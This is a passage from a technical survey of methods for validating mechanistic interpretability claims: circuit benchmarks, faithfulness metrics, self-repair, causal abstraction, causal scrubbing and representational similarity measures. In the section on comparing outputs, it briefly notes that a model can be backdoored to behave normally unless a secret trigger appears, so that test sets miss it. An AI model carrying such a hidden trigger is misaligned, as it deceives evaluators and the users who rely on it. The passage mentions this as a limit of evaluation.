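*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) fixed many of these choices in a benchmark for methods that find circuits. Its four tasks are indirect objects, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. Every prompt comes with fixed counterfactual prompts that supply the replacement activations. Researchers develop their methods on public data and submit the results for scoring on a private test set. For the indirect object task, the private set uses new names and objects.

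The benchmark uses the normalised faithfulness formula, which it applies to circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. Writing f(C_k) for the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a share k of the edges, it calculates two scores:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that do the task well, even if they do it better than the whole model. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures any difference from the model, so lower is better. At a given circuit size, a faithfulness of 1.3 raises CPR but adds 0.3 to CMD. CMD is therefore the better choice for explaining what the model does, including its mistakes. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) uses both scores and gives similar advice.

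Circuits often outperform the intact model. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), 79 heads kept about 60% of a model's margin in favour of the right label. After the circuit grew to 189 heads, it outperformed the intact model on both kinds of label tested. A random set of heads did far worse than the intact model, so the circuit's heads clearly matter, but a circuit that outperforms the model probably leaves out parts that lower the model's performance.

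*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalises methods for finding parts that strongly oppose the right answer, because a small circuit performs badly if a method adds such parts early on. This is a fair objection to using CMD to measure how well a method ranks parts. It is less convincing as an objection to using CMD to score circuits, because a circuit made mostly of opposing parts does behave differently from the model.

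On GPT-2 small's indirect object task, random circuits had a CMD of 0.75, and circuits found by the best methods had about 0.03. The 0.75 mostly reflects how the benchmark calculates the area. If every circuit with up to half the edges failed completely and only the whole model succeeded, joining the measured points with straight lines would give an area of exactly 0.75.

The best method overall uses gradients to estimate the effect of ablating each edge, which is much faster than ablating the edges one by one. Measuring the exact effects didn't always give better circuits. The resulting circuits were slightly better on GPT-2 small, but on Qwen 2.5 0.5B they had a CMD of 0.49, compared with 0.02 for the gradient method. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they used too few examples for the exact method, which is slow because it ablates each edge separately, and that the effects of ablating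 single edges may not predict the effect of ablating many together.

Because CPR and CMD weight all sizes equally, half of each score comes from circuits that contain at least half of the model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose a score that gives more weight to small circuits and no credit for overshooting. They compared two sets of circuits for subject-verb agreement. The first worked from the smallest sizes onward, while the second failed until its circuits contained about 1% of the model and then overshot. The second set scored slightly better on both CPR and CMD, but the first scored better on the new measure, by 0.76 to 0.59. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, evaluates each circuit in six ways to avoid relying on one number. This seems sensible, although someone could still report only the best of the six results.

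### Why an important part can look unimportant

In the network with P and B, ablating P has no effect because B compensates. Researchers call this self-repair. It is a serious problem for any method that ablates parts one at a time, because the method can give the most important part the lowest score.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found this in the indirect object circuit. Ablating the name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.14, while ablating the backups lowered it by 0.74, so the backups looked more important. They then repeated the experiment while holding later heads at their original values to stop them compensating. The name movers' effect rose to 1.16, and the backups' fell to 0.60. In the small network, holding B at 0 also prevents compensation, so ablating P lowers the score from 3 to 0.

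Holding later parts fixed helps us understand a known circuit, but it doesn't reliably help us find one. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues held all the later heads fixed during their search, they found worse circuits in GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen3-1.7B, the circuits were more specific to their task but less sufficient and less necessary.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the term "self-repair" is misleading because it suggests that a model detects damage and responds to it. Suppose head P outputs 5, and head B always outputs −0.4 times whatever P outputs, so B outputs −2 and the total is 3. If we ablate P, B's output rises from −2 to 0, so the total falls by only 3 even though we removed 5. The change in B's output partly offsets the loss, but B follows the same rule before and after the ablation.

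To tell such a rule from a backup that switches on, they varied the size of the intervention. Their main task was to judge statements true or false, using pairs of statements that differ in one fact. Suppose a neuron has activation a on a statement and a′ on its partner, with a midpoint of m. Setting the activation to v is then a "dose" of

$$\lambda = \frac{v - m}{a - m}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two statements, and −1 gives the neuron the value it has on the other statement. The usual ablations can correspond to almost any dose. If the neuron's activation is 4 on the current statement and 0 on the other, setting it to zero is a dose of −1. If the activations are 10 and 8, setting it to zero is a dose of −9, far outside the neuron's normal range.

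In each of four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Ahmad and colleagues found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the true-or-false verdict. They changed the dose to these neurons and measured how much each of 81 later parts contributed to the right verdict. They fitted a straight line to each part's contribution:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma \lambda$$

Here "own" is the part's contribution at a dose of 0, and γ is how strongly that contribution changes with the neurons' signal. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 parts. It was negative for 52 of these, which Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights, and positive for the other 16. The lines also predicted most of the variation at doses not used to fit them.

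The test was repeated on the indirect object circuit by changing the dose to two of the three name movers. Seven of the ten later heads followed the rule. All seven were counterweights, and five of them were backup name movers. The strongest was a negative name mover, with a slope about seven times as steep as that of the next strongest head.

This is good evidence that much apparent self-repair reflects opposition that existed before the ablation. The evidence for a straight-line relationship is weaker. A slightly curved line predicted the held-out doses about six times better, measured by squared error relative to the noise, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't favour a straight line over other smooth curves. The relationship did not hold at doses beyond −1. Their main experiments also cover just one task, and they chose the later parts because the weights of those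 parts were visibly related to words about truth or falsity.

Ablating the name movers understates their importance. Ablating a head by replacing its output with its average value also affects some heads more than others. For one of the two name movers, this put 40% of prompt pairs outside the range where the rule holds, compared with 8% for the other.

### Testing a circuit statistically

A faithfulness score of 87% is hard to interpret without knowing what a random circuit would score, or how much the result depends on which prompts someone happened to use. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turn the criteria into statistical tests. Each test has a null hypothesis, which the researcher assumes to be true until the data make it implausible. Three of the tests assume that the circuit is ideal:

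- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the model are about equally likely to score higher on a random prompt. Shi and colleagues allowed the circuit's chance of winning to be anywhere from 40% to 60%.
- **Independence.** Once we ablate the circuit, the remaining network's scores are statistically unrelated to the original model's.
- **Minimality.** Removing any edge from the circuit matters more than removing an irrelevant edge. To estimate the effect of irrelevant edges, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit and then removed edges from those.

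They tested two circuits compiled with Tracr and four that researchers had found in trained models:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both Tracr circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (predicts variable names in Python documentation) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Greater-than (predicts a later year) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
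| Indirect object identification | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The indirect object circuit fails Shi and colleagues' minimality test, although every head passed Wang and colleagues' version. Shi and colleagues test edges instead of heads, and they remove an edge from the full circuit without first removing anything else. An edge that matters only when its backups are gone would therefore look unnecessary. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of this circuit's edges, and about half of the greater-than circuit's, with little change in faithfulness.

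Passing one of these tests means only that the data didn't rule out an ideal circuit. With few prompts, a bad circuit might pass, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often this happens. The equivalence test also counts how often the circuit scores higher than the full model, but not by how much, so a circuit that scored 10 too high on half of the prompts and 10 too low on the rest would pass.

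Two easier tests compare the circuit with random ones, with the null hypothesis that the circuit is nothing special. In the sufficiency test, this means that the circuit beats at most 90% of random circuits. The indirect object and greater-than circuits exceeded that threshold even when the random circuits had 90% as many edges as the whole model. To test necessity, Shi and colleagues compared the damage from removing each circuit with the damage from removing random edges outside it. For all four discovered circuits, removing the circuit did significantly more damage. So these circuits are not arbitrary collections of parts, though they are far from ideal.

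Another problem is that researchers often watch the results come in, stop when they look good, or look harder where they expect failures. Ordinary confidence intervals aren't valid under these conditions. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, addresses this with intervals that stay valid however often someone checks them. The researcher first specifies a distribution of inputs, a distribution of interventions, and a score between 0 and 1. The method then gives an interval after every test, with a guarantee that

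$$P(\text{every interval contains the true average}) \ge 1 - \delta$$

where δ might be 5%. The researcher can therefore stop as soon as the lower end of the interval passes a chosen threshold.

The guarantee also holds if the researcher tests likely failures more often than the stated distribution would, because the method gives those tests less weight. Suppose 10% of interventions in that distribution are risky and score 0.2, while the rest score 1. The true average is 0.92, but if half of the tests use risky interventions, the plain average is 0.6. Weighting the risky tests by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and the others by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 brings the average back to 0.92. The guarantee requires that the inputs are independent draws from the stated distribution, that the researcher decides how to sample each intervention before seeing its score, and that the weights have a fixed upper limit. Always drawing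 a set share of the tests from the stated distribution ensures that limit.

Asiaee tested simplified versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits. In each test, he swapped some of the simplified network's internal values for those from another image, made the matching swap in the original, and compared the predictions. When each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, one simplified version agreed with the original 99% of the time, and 64 tests were enough to certify at least 90% agreement. When the chance was 50%, agreement fell to 69%, and none of the simplified versions could be certified at 90%. Concentrating the tests on likely failures doubled the number needed in the 10% case, so this approach seems better suited to finding problems than to certifying that there are few.

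For the indirect object identification task, Asiaee copied a circuit's activations from a normal run into a run on a corrupted prompt and measured how much of the normal logit difference this restored. After 357 tests, Asiaee certified that a 13-head circuit recovers at least 95% of the difference. But three name-mover heads alone recovered about 96%, and 110 tests were enough to certify that they recover at least 90%.

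Those three heads clearly aren't the whole mechanism. In the normal run, earlier heads have already determined which name the name movers should copy, so the name movers' activations contain the answer. The test also limits each prompt's score to between 0 and 1, which hides any overshooting. Asiaee says explicitly that the method certifies the estimate of a score but can't show that the score measures the right thing. More tests would narrow the interval around 96%, but they wouldn't reveal that the heads that worked out the answer are missing.

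## Testing whether a described algorithm matches the network's inner steps

Ablation can show that a set of parts produces a behaviour without showing what each part computes. To test a description of the inner steps, researchers write it as an algorithm with named variables and propose which activations hold each variable. They then check whether changing those activations has the same effect as changing the variable in the algorithm.

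### Swapping one variable

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network that adds three digits, a, b and c. The proposed algorithm first stores S = a + b and then outputs S + c. The outputs alone can't confirm that the network follows these steps, because a network that added b and c first would give the same answers.

An interchange intervention tests the proposal with two inputs. The base input is (1, 2, 3), for which the answer is 6, and the source input is (4, 5, 6), for which S is 4 + 5 = 9. In the algorithm, we replace S in the base run with 9 and get 9 + 3 = 12. In the network, we copy the activations that supposedly hold S from the source run into the base run, then run the later layers. If the proposal is correct, the network should also output 12. If those activations hold only a, it outputs 4 + 2 + 3 = 9.

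A single swap can mislead. Here, if the activations hold b + c instead, the swap also gives 1 + 11 = 12, because every digit in the source is 3 higher than in the base. With the source (4, 5, 9), the proposed algorithm still gives 12, but a network that stores b + c gives 1 + 14 = 15. With three digits there are a million pairs of base and source, and Geiger and colleagues require agreement on all of them. A network that stores b + c would agree with the algorithm on only 6.7% of the pairs.

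An older method trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a + b from the activations. But a probe can succeed by using information that the network itself never uses, and Geiger and colleagues construct a network where this happens. A swap avoids this mistake because replacing an unused activation leaves the output unchanged at 6.

### Causal abstraction

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, turn the swap test into a general definition. It starts from an alignment, which gives each variable of the algorithm its own group of activations and a rule for translating their values into the variable's value. Activations that the algorithm ignores go into a leftover group. Together, the rules give a translation τ from states of the network to states of the algorithm, and a translation ω from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm. The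 algorithm A is a causal abstraction of the network N if

$$\tau(N_i) = A_{\omega(i)}$$

for every intervention i that has a translation. Here N_i is the state of the network after the intervention, and choosing an input counts as part of the intervention. Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same state as translating the intervention and then carrying it out on the algorithm.

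Suppose a neuron in the adding network holds h = 2(a + b), and we translate h into the algorithm's variable S by halving it. We run the network on (1, 2, 3) and set h to 18. The network outputs 18/2 + 3 = 12, and halving h gives S = 9. If we instead translate the intervention first, "set h to 18" becomes "set S to 9", and the algorithm also outputs 12 on the same input.

If we set h to 7, S would have to be 3.5, which no two digits add up to. Under an alignment built from the network's ordinary runs, no change to the algorithm corresponds to this intervention, so the definition doesn't cover it. Copying activations from real runs avoids such values, at least for each variable separately. But because the test then uses only those activations, we learn little from a successful result about a network whose activations someone has pushed outside their normal range.

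Real networks rarely satisfy the definition exactly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output}}{\text{all swaps tested}}$$

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) needs a baseline for comparison, because a completely wrong alignment can score about 50% when there are only two possible outputs. IIA also depends on which inputs are paired for the swaps. If the source input is always the same as the base input, the swap changes nothing, and IIA is just the network's ordinary accuracy.

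In their 2021 work, Geiger and colleagues also tested two networks trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences full of words like "every", "no" and "not". BERT, a transformer, got 88.5% right on new sentences, and an older type of network got 46%. By swapping internal values between inputs, they found that BERT partly followed the tree-shaped algorithm that had produced the correct labels. They found no such structure in the older network.

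### Learning the alignment map

Early studies searched for alignments by trying one group of neurons after another. This is slow, and it can't find variables that share neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the problem with a tiny network that computes "x₁ and x₂", where each input is 0 or 1. It has two neurons:

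$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2$$

The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. Only the input (1, 1) passes, with a total of 1.88.

We might guess that h₁ stands for x₁. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Swapping x₁ in the algorithm gives "1 and 1", which is true. In the network, the swap raises h₁ from −0.34 to 0.60, but the total is only 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer is "false". The guess was wrong, although the network does keep the two inputs apart. Its weights merely rotate them by 20 degrees. Rotating back gives

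$$y_1 = 0.94h_1 + 0.34h_2 = x_1, \qquad y_2 = -0.34h_1 + 0.94h_2 = x_2$$

If we swap y₁ instead and then return to the original neurons, the total is 1.88 and the answer is "true".

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the rotation by gradient descent while keeping the network's weights fixed. The researcher first chooses how many rotated coordinates to assign to each variable. For each pair of inputs, DAS rotates the activations, copies the variable's coordinates from the source run into the base run, rotates back, and runs the rest of the network. The training loss is the cross-entropy between the network's output and the algorithm's output after the matching swap.

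On the matched-or-mismatched task from earlier, DAS reached an IIA of 100% for an algorithm that checks each pair separately and then compares the results. It also reached 100% on a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another when the sentences differ by one word. The variable in that test was the relation between the two differing words, such as "dog" implying "mammal".

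The language model's perfect score was misleading. Geiger and colleagues found that they could divide the aligned activations into one piece for each word. Activations that encode both words also determine the relation between them, so the swaps succeed even if the network hasn't yet computed that relation. In the adding network, activations that hold a and b separately would likewise pass every swap for a + b. Researchers can detect this problem by looking for smaller pieces that they can swap independently. On the matched-or-mismatched task, the activations didn't divide this way, which is much better evidence that the network had computed the relation.

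### Causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention usually changes a variable and checks that the output changes correctly. Causal scrubbing instead replaces activations with others that should be equivalent and checks that the network still performs well. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues describe it in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* as a way to evaluate hypotheses about what information each part of a model contains and how the model combines it. Redwood Research, the AI safety group where the method originated, applies it in the post series *Causal Scrubbing* to induction in a small language model and to a model that checks whether brackets balance.

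A hypothesis consists of an algorithm and a map from the network's parts to the algorithm's variables. For each input, the procedure works backwards from the output:

1. If the hypothesis includes a part, recompute its activation from a randomly chosen input that gives its variable the same value.
2. If the hypothesis leaves a part out, use an activation from any random input.
3. Treat whatever feeds into those parts in the same way, back to the start of the network.

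Suppose we think that one location in the adding network holds a + b and another holds c. When the network runs on (1, 2, 3), we can replace the first location's activation with its activation on (3, 0, 2), where a + b is also 3, and the second's with its activation on (9, 9, 3), where c is also 3. If the hypothesis is right, the output is still 3 + 3 = 6. If the first location instead holds a and the second holds b + c, the output becomes 3 + 12 = 15.

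After many such runs, the researcher measures how much of the network's performance remains, usually as the percentage of loss recovered. Although a low score refutes the hypothesis, a high score doesn't confirm it, partly because errors can cancel in the average. Suppose one part of the network helps on half of the prompts and hurts on the other half, so that the loss is 1 on the first half and 3 on the second. A hypothesis that omits this part might give a scrubbed loss of 2 on every prompt. The average is 2 in both cases, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss even though the scrubbed loss is wrong on every prompt. Comparing the original and scrubbed predictions prompt by prompt would reveal the error.

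A hypothesis can also pass because it allows almost no replacements. If we propose that every part depends on every detail of the input, only the original input counts as equivalent, so scrubbing changes nothing and the score is perfect. A good score is therefore stronger evidence when the hypothesis treats many different inputs as equivalent.

Another limit of causal scrubbing, identified by Geiger and colleagues in *Causal Abstraction*, is that it uses the algorithm only to choose replacement inputs and never intervenes on the algorithm itself. It therefore can't establish that changing a variable has the right effect, which interchange interventions test. They classify causal scrubbing as a form of ablation.

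### Checking each step and all the steps together

Both methods judge success by the network's final output. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* that this does not directly check the intermediate steps. Their alternative draws on abstract interpretation, a technique for analysing programs with simplified values. For example, an analyst who tracks only signs can tell that a positive number times a negative number is negative without knowing either number.

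They divide the network N and the description A into the same number of steps. A function α translates activations into the description's symbols, and a function γ translates symbols back into activations. Writing N₁:ᵢ for the first i steps and N₍>ᵢ₎ for the rest, each of the following has to hold for at least a share 1 − ε of inputs x:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Component equivalence:}\quad & \alpha_i(N_{1:i}(x)) = A_i(\alpha_{i-1}(N_{1:i-1}(x))) \\
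\text{Prefix equivalence:}\quad & \alpha_i(N_{1:i}(x)) = A_{1:i}(\alpha_0(x)) \\
\text{Component replaceability:}\quad & N(x) = N_{>i}(\gamma_i(A_i(\alpha_{i-1}(N_{1:i-1}(x))))) \\
\text{Prefix replaceability:}\quad & N(x) = N_{>i}(\gamma_i(A_{1:i}(\alpha_0(x))))
\end{aligned}$$

Component equivalence runs one step of the described algorithm on the network's own state and checks that the result matches the network's next state. Prefix equivalence runs the algorithm from the beginning, so any mistakes carry forward. The replaceability axioms insert the algorithm's result, from either one step or all the steps so far, into the network and check that the final output stays the same.

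A described algorithm can match each of the network's steps on most inputs and still be wrong much more often as a whole. If each of ten steps is wrong on a different 5% of inputs, the whole description can be wrong on 50% of inputs, and with twenty such steps it can be wrong on all of them.

Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a two-layer transformer they had trained on 2-SAT, a logic problem. Each input is a list of ten conditions, such as "x₀ or not x₁", on five true-or-false variables. The model predicts whether any assignment of the variables satisfies all ten conditions, and it was right on 99.76% of test inputs. In their description, the first layer reads the conditions, 34 neurons in the second layer check various assignments, and the model outputs "satisfiable" if any of those neurons fires.

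The 34 neurons are described in two ways. The simple version lists assignments for each neuron and predicts that the neuron fires if any of them works. The detailed version uses decision trees, which can also represent cases where an assignment that works makes a neuron less likely to fire. The table gives the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for each error rate.

| Test | Simple version | Decision trees |
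| --- | --- | --- |
| Conditions read by the first layer don't match | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| Answer changes after replacing the first layer | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Pattern of firing neurons doesn't match | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Answer changes after replacing everything up to those neurons | 0.29% | 1.3% |

The simple version is worse at predicting which neurons fire but better at preserving the answer. A researcher who looked only at outputs would choose it, even though it fits the inner steps less well. This is the best argument for the equivalence axioms, though even the other version mispredicts which neurons fire on almost a fifth of inputs.

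The replacement results also depend on γ. Palumbo and colleagues counted a neuron as firing when its activation exceeded 0.5, but set the activation to 2 when they translated "firing" back. Without this higher value, the answer changed on 13.5% of inputs for the simple version and 24.9% for the decision trees.

Palumbo and colleagues also tested a known description of a small transformer that adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by 113. The description matched the network perfectly on their test inputs when they counted two inner states as equal if both had the same effect on everything downstream. When they instead rounded the values in the second step to one decimal place, the equivalence axioms failed on essentially every input. They acknowledge that the looser standard, based on downstream effects, makes these axioms less able to validate the inner steps. They consider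 the four axioms necessary for a valid description but not always sufficient.

### Any network can match any algorithm if the map is free enough

DAS allows only rotations and similar linear maps, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without the restriction. They proved that some invertible map then aligns any algorithm for a task with any network, and passes every interchange intervention, under five assumptions:

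- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

These conditions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that randomly initialised transformers almost certainly satisfy the second, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce every output in practice.

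The reason is roughly that every input leaves a unique pattern of activations, so an unrestricted map can identify the input, calculate the algorithm's variable from it and put the result in a separate coordinate. Swapping that coordinate usually creates a combination that no normal run produces, so we can choose to map it back to activations that make the network give the algorithm's answer. The map is then doing the computation that we wanted to find in the network. Chalmers's machine with a record of its inputs counted as a prime-tester for much the same reason.

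The axioms of Palumbo and colleagues seem open to the same trick, because an unrestricted α could also identify the input and calculate whatever the description requires. This is much less of a worry in their case studies, which use simple translations such as thresholds and linear maps.

A proof that a map exists doesn't mean that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps of increasing complexity. The non-linear maps were invertible neural networks. They first tested the maps on a small three-layer network and the matched-or-mismatched task. With linear maps, the IIA for the pair-by-pair algorithm fell substantially in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the variables are no longer there. With non-linear maps, it was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex map scored over 80% even on an untrained network with random weights.

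Further experiments tested indirect object identification in Pythia, a family of language models with public snapshots from throughout training. The algorithm had one inner variable, which recorded whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. The models with 31 and 70 million parameters never learn this task, but non-linear maps still aligned the algorithm with them. Alignment was perfect for untrained models of every size. The model with 410 million parameters starts to learn the task around training step 3,000, yet an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) at every stage, including before training.

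These experiments go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task, but they fall short of it in one case. For an algorithm that copies the first item of the matched-or-mismatched task and computes the rest in one step, IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to maps that were too small.

The result is a serious problem for any study that reports a high IIA from a flexible map. It doesn't affect tests like the three-digit example, where we specify the activations in advance and copy them unchanged. Sun and Toneva conclude more generally that aligning with an algorithm is necessary for a network to implement it, but not sufficient.

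### Limiting the map

The obvious response is to restrict the map's complexity, for example by allowing only linear maps. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps came close to perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) only at the end of training, and their scores roughly followed the model's own performance. Sutter and colleagues say this result inclines them towards linear maps, but that they can't justify the intuition formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may be doing part of the task themselves.

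Researchers can instead report IIA for a range of maps, from simple to complex. As training progressed, simpler maps became sufficient, so the complexity needed seems to reflect something the network has learned. But nobody has a principled rule for how much complexity is too much, and researchers who used probes argued over the same question for years without settling it.

Another response is to test the map on inputs it wasn't trained on. When Sutter and colleagues tested the map on names that weren't in its training data, the IIA was low, which suggests that the map had partly memorised names. However, the high scores for untrained networks also came from held-out inputs, which were of the same kind as the training inputs. New examples of the same kind are therefore too easy a test. The held-out set should differ from the training set in some way that is irrelevant to the algorithm, such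 as the names here.

Two controls are easy to run. The first fits the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network, as is done with sparse autoencoders, and checks whether it scores just as well. The second uses the same input as base and source. An invertible map then leaves the activations unchanged, so a network that can't do the task will fail however complex the map is. This second control rules out the small Pythia models, but it doesn't detect a network that solves the task with a different algorithm.

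The restriction on the map also needs a justification other than the score it produces. For transformers, linear maps are a good first choice because the attention and MLP blocks start by multiplying the rescaled residual stream by weight matrices, which lets them read a linearly stored variable directly. An eight-layer map, by contrast, might extract something that the next block cannot compute. But some networks store information non-linearly. In 2024, Róbert Csordás and colleagues reported that recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, learned to store sequences this way. A linear search could miss a variable that such a network stores and uses.

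## Comparing two parts by their activations and weights

Interchange interventions require a description of an algorithm, but researchers often have two parts and no such description for either. They may want to know whether a transcoder matches its layer, or how much a layer changed during fine-tuning. They usually calculate one similarity score from the parts' outputs, activations or weights.

### Comparing outputs

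The simplest method is to run both parts, f and g, on the same inputs and take the cosine similarity of their outputs:

$$S_{\text{out}}(f, g) = \frac{\sum_i f(x_i) \cdot g(x_i)}{\sqrt{\sum_i \|f(x_i)\|^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i \|g(x_i)\|^2}}$$

This score is 1 when one part's outputs are a positive multiple of the other's across all inputs tested. For classifiers, researchers often report the share of inputs on which both give the same answer, and for language models they often use the KL divergence.

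All of these scores can miss differences on inputs that nobody tested. For example, the lookup table's score against the split network is 1 on the inputs −3 and 2, but 0.35 once we add the input 5. An attacker can exploit this with a backdoor, by training a model to behave normally unless its input contains a secret trigger. A test set without the trigger then gives a score close to 1.

### Comparing activations

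Comparing activations is harder because the neurons of two networks have no fixed correspondence, and one layer may be wider than the other. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, avoided matching neurons by comparing which inputs each network treats as similar. Their measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which in its linear form is

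$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

X and Y hold the two networks' activations, with one row per input, one column per neuron, and each column's average subtracted. The F means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA runs from 0 to 1. It doesn't change if we reorder the neurons, rotate the activation space, or multiply all the activations by the same number.

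A similarity measure can ignore every invertible linear change to the activations, on the grounds that the next layer's weights could undo any of them. Kornblith and colleagues proved that such a measure becomes useless once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are test inputs. With 100 inputs and 100 or more neurons, an invertible linear map can usually turn one network's activations into any other network's, so all pairs of networks get the same score.

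CKA therefore still reacts to some changes that don't matter. The split network and the rescaled network differ only in the scale of one neuron, but the CKA between their neurons is 0.91 on the inputs −1, 0 and 1. On the same inputs, the CKA between the split network's neurons and the one-neuron network's two internal values (its neuron and its direct path) is 0.96. The one-neuron network is therefore the closer match by CKA, even though only it responds differently to ablation.

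Larger studies have also found that CKA doesn't always reflect how similar two networks' functions are. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2026) analysed two-layer linear networks and found that they can have similar activations without computing similar functions, and vice versa. For example, if two networks share a first layer but have different second layers, their hidden activations have a CKA of 1 whatever the networks output.

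*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) concludes that similar representations are sufficient for functional similarity. This does not necessarily contradict Braun, Grant and Saxe, because it defines functional similarity by whether two sets of activations are equally useful for predicting some output, while they look at what each network actually outputs. Two networks can have equally useful activations but use them differently, and so produce different outputs.

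Even by the more generous definition, a low CKA is weak evidence of a difference. *Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?* (2026) compared how well simple readouts could recover physical measurements from the activations of eight vision models. Across all 28 pairs of models, the correlation between CKA and the difference in readout accuracy was 0.03. For example, CLIP and SigLIP 2 had a CKA of 0.41 but were closer in accuracy than DINOv2 and DINOv3, which had a CKA of 0.88.

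*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes language models trained to have a low CKA with one another. Training lowered the CKA, but the models' predictions remained very similar. An optimiser can therefore change the score without changing the model's behaviour much, which makes CKA a poor target for training a substitute. It seems better suited to its original purpose of finding corresponding layers in networks trained from different starting points.

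### Comparing weights

Weights describe what a part does on every input, so comparing them doesn't require test data. If a and b list the weights of two parts with the same shape, their cosine similarity is

$$S_{\text{weights}}(a, b) = \frac{\sum_k a_k b_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k a_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k b_k^2}}$$

Swapping two neurons can lower this score from 1 to 0 without changing the function, as we saw with the split network. Because of this weight symmetry, a low score is very weak evidence that two separately trained networks compute different things. The score is more useful for comparing checkpoints from one training run, because training doesn't normally shuffle the neurons.

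*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the known symmetries. Reordering the neurons alone gives a layer of 10 neurons 3,628,800 equivalent sets of weights. We can also rescale the weights of ReLU neurons. For a tanh neuron, we can flip the signs of the incoming and outgoing weights together, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z).

Changes of basis are possible wherever a network multiplies by two matrices in a row with no nonlinearity between them. For any invertible matrix G,

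$$W_2 W_1 = (W_2 G^{-1})(G W_1)$$

Attention heads have two such pairs. A head's query and key matrices determine where it attends only through their product, and its value and output matrices likewise determine what it writes only through theirs. Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models*, worked out how these symmetries fit together in a complete language model:

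| Part of the model | Changes that leave the function the same |
| --- | --- |
| Residual stream | Reorder its entries, in the same way in every layer |
| Query and key matrices of a head | Change the basis of one and undo it in the other |
| Value and output matrices of a head | Change the basis of one and undo it in the other |
| Heads in a layer | Reorder them |
| MLP neurons | Reorder them |
| Vocabulary | Renumber the tokens, in the same way at the input and the output |

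They note that this list is incomplete. For example, it leaves out a rescaling that normalisation layers allow, and the rescalings and sign flips that depend on the type of neuron.

Mathematicians have shown that the list is complete for some networks. For example, if two tanh networks compute the same function, then under certain conditions their weights differ only by reordering and sign flips. ReLU networks can have further symmetries. A neuron that computes ReLU(ax + b) with a = 0 always outputs 0 whether b is 0 or −1, but no positive rescaling turns 0 into −1. Two ReLU networks can therefore compute the same function even if no reordering and rescaling makes their weights match. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments in which these extra symmetries became less likely in wider networks and more likely in deeper ones.

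For attention heads, we can multiply each head's query and key matrices together and compare the products, since any change of basis cancels. This doesn't work for an ordinary MLP block because the nonlinearity between its two matrices prevents us from multiplying them together.

### Bilinear layers

A bilinear layer replaces the usual nonlinearity with multiplication:

$$f(x) = D\big((Lx) \odot (Rx)\big)$$

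The matrices L and R each take weighted sums of the inputs. The layer multiplies the two resulting lists entry by entry, written ⊙, and D combines the products into the outputs. Researchers usually append a constant 1 to the input, which gives the layer bias terms and lets its outputs depend on single inputs as well as products of two inputs.

We can now multiply the matrices out. Each output is a sum of products of two inputs, with fixed coefficients:

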